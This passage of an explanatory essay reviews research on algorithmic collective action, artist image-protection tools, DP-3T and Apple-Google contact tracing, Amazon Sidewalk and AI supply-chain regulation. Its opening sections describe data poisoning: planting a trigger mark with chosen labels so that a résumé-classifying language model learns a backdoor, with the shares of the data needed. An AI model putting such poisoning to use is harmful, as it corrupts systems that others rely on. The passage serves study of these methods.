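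Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, calculate how large a group has to be. In one of their cases, members add an unusual mark to their data and label it with the outcome they want, so that a model trained on this data learns to connect the two. If the company trains the best possible classifier, the share of the population needed for a success rate S\* is at most

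Δξ / (1 − S\* + Δξ)

where ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark, and Δ is the lead of the strongest competing label over the desired one in such data. If one record in 1,000 carries the mark and the lead is 0.5, a group of about 0.5 percent is enough for 90 percent success. If the mark appears in one record in 100, the figure rises to 4.8 percent.

They tested the theory on a language model that predicted skills from nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. Members inserted a small dash every 20 words. When they could also change the skill labels in the training data, they controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 altered résumés, under 0.5 percent of the data. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 percent of the résumés with the target skill, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole dataset. Even then, they couldn't reliably make that skill the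 model's top prediction. The second result is probably the better guide to many real services, because users rarely control the labels.

Even small groups have to form, and Hardt and colleagues note that people may prefer to let others do the work. If members get the full benefit of the group's success minus 0.2 for joining, and outsiders get half the full benefit, joining makes sense only once the group's success exceeds 0.4, so somebody may have to pay the early members.

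The POTs credit design assumed access to the provider's data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) relaxes this assumption by letting a group estimate its influence from its own data and the size of the training set. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect a model. This noise can also make collective action less effective.

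Theoretical work has also addressed the arms-race objection. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) analyze several groups acting on one classifier. If a group with 2 percent of the data attaches a mark to one label and a group with 3 percent attaches the same mark to another, the smaller group loses its guarantee of success. If both want the same label, their shares add up to 5 percent. This supports the fear that larger groups can overpower smaller ones, but it also suggests that groups with similar aims should coordinate.

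The connection to POTs weakens along this line of research. Hardt and colleagues cite the 2020 paper only as one of several examples of socially beneficial uses of adversarial methods. Battiloro and colleagues trace the field to Hardt and colleagues and to data leverage, and do not mention POTs in their survey of related work.

### Protecting images, and correcting a model that stays fixed

The best-known tools of this kind, Glaze and NightShade, are meant to protect artists by making small changes to images that disrupt AI models trained on them. Together they have more than 8.8 million downloads, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025). Both fit the definition of a POT, although it is unclear whether their developers drew on the idea.

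Their protection has turned out to be fragile. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that Glaze often failed even when imitators made no effort to get around it. Artists can't check how vulnerable they are, so the tools can give them a false sense of security. Protection also has to work for every artist, while an imitator may need to copy only one. In 2025, researchers presented *LightShed*, a method that learns from publicly available protected images to recognize and remove the changes. It detected 99.98 percent of NightShade images without misidentifying any clean ones. The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, said they wanted to warn artists about the tools' weaknesses.

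Once a company has copied a protected image, the artist can't update the protection, and the company can wait for a better model or a way to remove the protection. In *Test-Time Collective Action*, Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) cite this weakness as a reason to act when people use a model instead of when a company trains it, and they name POTs as a starting point. Creager also co-wrote *Online Algorithmic Recourse by Collective Action* (2024), a paper on coordinated users that cites POTs.

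Their example is a photo-sharing service whose software mislabels some users' pictures more often than others', so fewer people find them. The users pool their queries to the service and train their own copy of its model on the answers. They use the copy to compute one faint pattern for each kind of picture, and each user adds the matching pattern to a picture before uploading it. The service's model never changes, so the inner level of the POTs problem disappears.

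In tests on standard image collections, including one of faces, the patterns closed most of the accuracy gap for the worst-served groups. Users who worked alone needed 105 to 308 times as many queries in total to get similar results, and groups as small as five to ten members could benefit from pooling. A group that size is far easier to organize than thousands of borrowers. However, a provider could respond by retraining its model. The method also relies on honest users, because someone could add the pattern for one kind of picture to a picture of something else.

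## From the algorithm to the infrastructure that produces it, 2020–2026

POTs and their successors act on one service or model at a time. They leave alone the clouds and phones on which companies build these services, which Gürses's group has studied since 2020. In March of that year, weeks after the main POTs paper appeared, she and Roel Dobbe wrote the introduction to a seminar at TU Delft, in collaboration with Martha Poon. Gürses and Dobbe (2020), in *Seminar on Programmable Infrastructures*, distinguish three terms:

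- **Common infrastructure** means the physical, institutional and human structures that organize daily life, such as roads, sewers, hospitals and schools. Societies have had a long time to work out how to govern them.
- **Computational infrastructure** means clouds together with the phones and other devices attached to them. Companies use it to produce and run digital services, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Apple dominate it.
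- **Programmable infrastructure** is the project of laying computational infrastructure over common infrastructure. Its advocates promise that this will make roads or hospitals as easy to reconfigure as software.

A town that wants to move traffic can rebuild a junction, which may take years. A navigation app can move the same traffic in minutes by giving drivers different directions. Gürses and Dobbe raise five features of such projects, mostly in the form of questions:

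1. **Managing people.** Through phones, a traffic system can steer drivers as well as control the lights.
2. **Built-in values.** Cloud services standardize software functions, which can make it harder for a local organization to test a whole system. A hospital that rents its login service, for example, may be unable to check how well it protects patients.
3. **New economics.** Public bodies have to keep paying technology companies, and may start to treat political questions as optimization problems. A city could choose bus routes by minimizing total travel time when it would once have negotiated with each neighbourhood.
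4. **The power of cloud companies.** A city may want its data centre to produce fewer emissions, but the company that owns the centre also answers to investors.
5. **Avoiding democratic control.** Airbnb and Uber entered cities through their users, so no city had to sign a contract with them first.

The text is a research agenda and contains no data on any of the five. A group at Delft has since worked on parts of it. In late 2024, the web page of TU Delft's *Programmable Infrastructures Project* listed Donald Bertulfo's work on agile development and clouds, Corinne Cath's on cloud computing in the justice system, Nishant Shankar's on the business of software development, and Agathe Balayn's on how companies produce machine-learning models.

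### Contact tracing on Apple's and Google's phones

In spring 2020, governments wanted apps that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) proposed DP-3T, a protocol for such apps. Gürses was one of the paper's 34 listed authors and the only one from TU Delft.

Each phone starts with a secret seed, SK, and replaces it every day by applying a function H that nobody can run backwards:

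SK(t+1) = H(SK(t))

The phone derives random-looking identifiers from the day's seed and broadcasts each one over Bluetooth for a fixed time. If that time is 15 minutes, the phone needs 96 identifiers a day. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive. A user who tests positive can upload the seed from the first day they were probably contagious. Other phones download that seed, recreate the identifiers and look for matches in their own records. Because H can't be reversed, the seed doesn't reveal identifiers from earlier days, though in the simplest version an eavesdropper can link an infected person's broadcasts from the contagious days.

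The main alternative was a centralized design, in which a server creates the identifiers and does the matching. Whoever controls that server can learn who met whom. Singapore, which pioneered this design, later gave its police access to the app's data.

Both designs had a practical problem because iPhones normally blocked an app from using Bluetooth unless the user had it open. French officials said that Apple refused their request to lift this restriction for their planned app, according to NDTV's *France Accuses Apple of Refusing Help With StopCovid App*. Apple and Google had meanwhile announced that they would build contact tracing into their own operating systems, and they used a protocol very similar to DP-3T.

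Gürses also co-wrote a later account of what happened with Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, *Deploying decentralized, privacy-preserving proximity tracing* (2022). More than 40 apps used the Apple–Google framework, with an estimated 90 million downloads or more. The companies' involvement quickly created an international standard, but it also let them decide what the apps could compute.

The first version of Apple and Google's interface gave apps only summaries of a user's contacts and couldn't add up exposure over a day. Suppose a health authority wants to warn anyone who spends 15 minutes a day near infected people. Someone who has three 6-minute encounters in a day has reached 18 minutes, but the app can't get that total directly. Developers of the Swiss, Spanish, Portuguese and Estonian apps worked around the limit with repeated queries, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours.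 Apple and Google eventually fixed this in version 1.6.

The companies also withheld each day's key until it had expired, so that nobody could rebroadcast an infected person's identifiers and cause false alarms. But a user who reported a positive test on Monday might still be infectious that day, so most apps had to upload Monday's key on Tuesday without involving the user. An attacker could misuse the extra authorization for this later upload to submit false keys.

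The companies made their case on privacy grounds. Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) promised that the system would share no location data, match contacts only on the user's phone, and serve only public health authorities. Users had to turn it on, and health authorities could still set the thresholds for a warning. In BBC News' *Coronavirus* (2020), the computer scientist Max Van Kleek defended the companies' caution, arguing that sensitive data is more likely to leak once collected.

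These are good reasons to keep location and contact records away from governments, and the DP-3T team shared them. But these reasons don't explain why apps couldn't total a day's exposure, since a later version allowed it. Still, Troncoso and colleagues found that the main difficulties worldwide were procedural and social. For instance, health services were slow to send people the codes they needed to report a test, and many people doubted that the apps were accurate or private. The phone companies' control did limit the apps, but it probably wasn't the main reason some of them achieved little.

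### How Amazon turned speakers into a network

People had to choose to use contact tracing, whereas Amazon included its customers' devices by default in Sidewalk, a wireless network built out of those devices. In *The PET Paradox* (2026), van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses examine Amazon's use in Sidewalk of privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques such as encryption that limit by design what others can learn from data. They first circulated the study in December 2024, before publishing it in the proceedings of a privacy conference.

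Suppose a dog wearing a Sidewalk tracker runs past a stranger's house. The tracker sends a short radio message to the stranger's Echo speaker or Ring camera, which acts as a gateway. The gateway forwards the message over the stranger's internet connection to Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the tracker's manufacturer receives it. The owner then sees the dog's location in the manufacturer's app.

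In June 2021, Amazon used a software update to turn Echo and Ring devices in the United States into gateways unless their owners opted out. Echo owners got an email a month earlier, and owners of both brands got a notice in their app a week before the change. By March 2023, Amazon said the network covered more than 90 percent of the US population, and it now says about 95 percent. It repeated the opt-out rollout in Canada and Mexico in February 2026. Amazon gets a national network without building one, since the owners pay for the devices, the electricity and the internet connection.

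Three layers of encryption hide a message's contents from gateway owners and from Amazon, and changing identifiers make devices harder to track. Gateway owners don't learn whose device is using their connection. Amazon can still see who made the device, its battery level, how many messages it sends, which gateway it used and where that gateway is. Amazon couldn't read a door sensor's message that a door had opened, but it could see how often the sensor sent messages. The manufacturer's server also has to run in AWS, so customers must trust Amazon as its host.

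Amazon describes Sidewalk as a community network that helps neighbours find pets and lost valuables and keeps devices working outside the home. The company stresses that participation is optional, that manufacturers connect for free, and that each customer contributes at most 500 megabytes of data a month. One manufacturer recalled Amazon calling Sidewalk "merely a transport shell" whose contents were entirely up to the manufacturer. Van Gend and colleagues took this account from Amazon's documents, public statements and business partners, because none of the 13 Amazon employees they approached replied.

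They identified sixteen outside manufacturers that had adopted Sidewalk. Fifteen design devices for businesses or public bodies, though nine of these also sell to consumers. This fits poorly with the idea that Sidewalk is a way for neighbours to help each other.

### What manufacturers have to change

Van Gend and colleagues interviewed nine people between November 2023 and January 2024: eight executives and engineers from manufacturers that use Sidewalk, and one executive who had not adopted it. They compared the interviews with Amazon's technical documents and press coverage. To connect a product, a manufacturer has to make changes in several areas:

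- **The factory.** The manufacturer buys a small security device, sends it to Amazon for programming, and connects it to a computer on the production line to give each product its encryption keys. It must also send Amazon a record of the products it makes.
- **The product.** Engineers choose from five approved development kits. According to one interviewee, they must also use FreeRTOS, an operating system maintained by AWS. Another manufacturer had already joined when Amazon introduced this rule, and had to change how it developed its software.
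- **Maintenance.** The manufacturer must provide security updates for at least four years after it ships the last unit, and install Amazon's own updates within a set period.
- **The cloud.** All messages must pass through a server in AWS, even if the manufacturer then sends them elsewhere.

The paradox in the title is that the PETs limit some flows of data but also help Amazon turn household devices into a network and give it influence over how other companies make their products. Van Gend and colleagues acknowledge that Amazon's rules raise security standards in an industry with a poor record. Standards bodies set the rules for other wireless standards, such as Bluetooth and Matter, but Amazon alone governs Sidewalk and can change the terms or shut the network down.

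Amazon also made an exception for one manufacturer that nearly abandoned Sidewalk because the necessary hardware didn't seem worth the cost. Amazon wrote special software for it, although this meant the products didn't use the full security scheme. The exception weakens the claim that security needs determined the requirements, and suggests that a manufacturer Amazon wants to keep has some bargaining power.

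Manufacturers have a commercial reason to worry about the data Amazon can see. Two interviewees expected that Amazon was using it to gauge demand for their products, and two more were sure of it. Five weren't concerned, partly because they trusted their patents or brands, or thought Amazon wouldn't enter their business. In January 2026, Ring announced sensors similar to some that other companies already sold for Sidewalk, but van Gend and colleagues don't claim that Amazon developed them using those companies' data.

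A single qualitative study like this can establish that the requirements exist and show how they changed work at several companies, but not how far Sidewalk has increased Amazon's power over the industry. That would take figures on how many manufacturers moved to AWS because of Sidewalk and what leaving would cost them. Seven of the eight adopters managed their devices within AWS, but several interviewees said existing ties to Amazon, such as using AWS or selling through its shop, had influenced their decision to join. Interviewees also disagreed about how hard it is to use another cloud. One said passing data on to Microsoft's took a fraction of a millisecond, while another thought it was harder than people claim.

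Van Gend and colleagues see a similar pattern at Apple. Since 2021, app developers have had to ask iPhone users for permission to track them across other companies' apps. Depending on the study, between 11 and 50 percent of users agree. Apple gives advertisers faster and more detailed results for ads bought through Apple than for ads bought elsewhere, and its share of the advertising market has tripled. Van Gend and colleagues point out that businesses that rely on surveillance will lose money when privacy protection works, so their losses are weak evidence of a problem. The better terms Apple gives its own advertising business are stronger evidence.

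There are other ways to build such a network. Helium, for example, rewards gateway owners with cryptocurrency and gives manufacturers more choice of cloud company. So a shared network doesn't technically require one company's cloud, although van Gend and colleagues don't test whether the alternatives could match Sidewalk's coverage.

### Regulating how companies produce AI

The group has also applied this focus on production to AI policy. In *Misguided*, Balayn and Gürses (2024) argue that lawmakers should regulate production environments, meaning the services, tools and working methods with which companies build and continually change software. In their view, rules about AI models will always lag behind the latest technique. They point out that the EU added articles on general-purpose AI to its AI Act very late in the process, while the agile methods behind digital services have developed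 for decades with little regulation.

Their example is a chatbot that answers questions about missing parcels. The post office gets it from Salesforce, which may adapt it using some of the post office's data. Salesforce may rely on a language model from OpenAI, which trains its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, with chips from NVIDIA and perhaps data labelled by crowdworkers. Each company can change its part at any time. If the chatbot gets worse, the post office may not know which change caused it, and even if it does, it may be too small a customer to get the change reversed.

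The same arrangement can undo a fix. Suppose Salesforce finds that the chatbot refuses to answer 10 percent of questions from people who write in a second language, but only 5 percent from everyone else. It adjusts the confidence score required for an answer, and both rates become 5 percent. OpenAI then updates its model, which changes the scores. With Salesforce's settings unchanged, the rates become 12 and 4 percent. Someone would have to test the whole chain again after every update.

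Balayn and Gürses expect the largest companies to be best at this kind of coordination because they already control much of the chain. A legal demand for trustworthy AI could therefore make these companies more powerful, much as Amazon's privacy requirements increased its power over manufacturers. The argument is plausible, but they give no measured case of a fix that failed this way. Customers can also often choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the supplier retires it.

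Some recent evidence suggests that science, at least, depends on large suppliers. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analyzed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that refer to large AI models. Papers whose authors received cloud credits from companies were less likely to involve models that anyone can download. In the Global South, models available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4 to 10 percent of the papers that used or built on a model. The researchers stress that these are associations, so the credits may not have caused the choice of model. Dependence also isn't universal. China had the lowest share of work with interface-only models, and among papers with no identified funding, about 83 percent involved a downloadable model.

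### The AI Act's supply-chain duties

Balayn and Gürses welcome the AI Act's attention to "value chains", but doubt that it can handle continuous updates and many suppliers. The Act partly addresses these problems. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the original provider's duties. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its provider the information and technical access the provider needs. Article 72 partly fills the gap that Deman found by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems in use and, where relevant, to analyze how they interact with other AI systems.

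These duties would probably do little for the post office. A chatbot that tracks parcels is unlikely to count as high-risk, so neither article is likely to apply. The rules for high-risk systems are also still on hold under a 2026 amendment to the Act. Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, is more useful here because it requires the makers of general-purpose models to give companies such as Salesforce up-to-date documentation. But it doesn't require OpenAI to delay an update until Salesforce has tested it, and it gives the post office no right to the documentation.

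Balayn and Gürses overstate one gap in the Act when they write that law enforcement and migration authorities are exempt from it. The Act treats many of these authorities' uses of AI as high-risk, although it gives them several exceptions and excludes national security entirely. Production environments are also partly regulated. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to make it easier for customers to switch providers, and the European Commission has been investigating whether to apply its rules for dominant digital "gatekeepers" to cloud computing.

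The strongest reason to keep regulating models is that some dangers come from what a model can do. The AI Act's rules on "systemic risk" are based on this reasoning. They require companies to test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions help with weapons development and cyberattacks among the risks. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, a stable supply chain doesn't make it safe, because a criminal could use it directly, without a chatbot company or post office in between.

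Balayn and Gürses accept that AI models themselves cause harms, such as bias, false answers, privacy leaks and copyright infringement. They don't discuss dangerous capabilities. They also say that companies present incremental progress in AI as breakthroughs. That may be true of a parcel-delivery chatbot, but it understates how much more capable models have since become.

Rules for production environments could still help to control dangerous models. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, and a regulator could require data centre owners to check what their customers are building. Such a rule would come too late for a model that people have already downloaded. Balayn and Gürses don't propose specific rules, so it is hard to judge how much of this their approach would cover.
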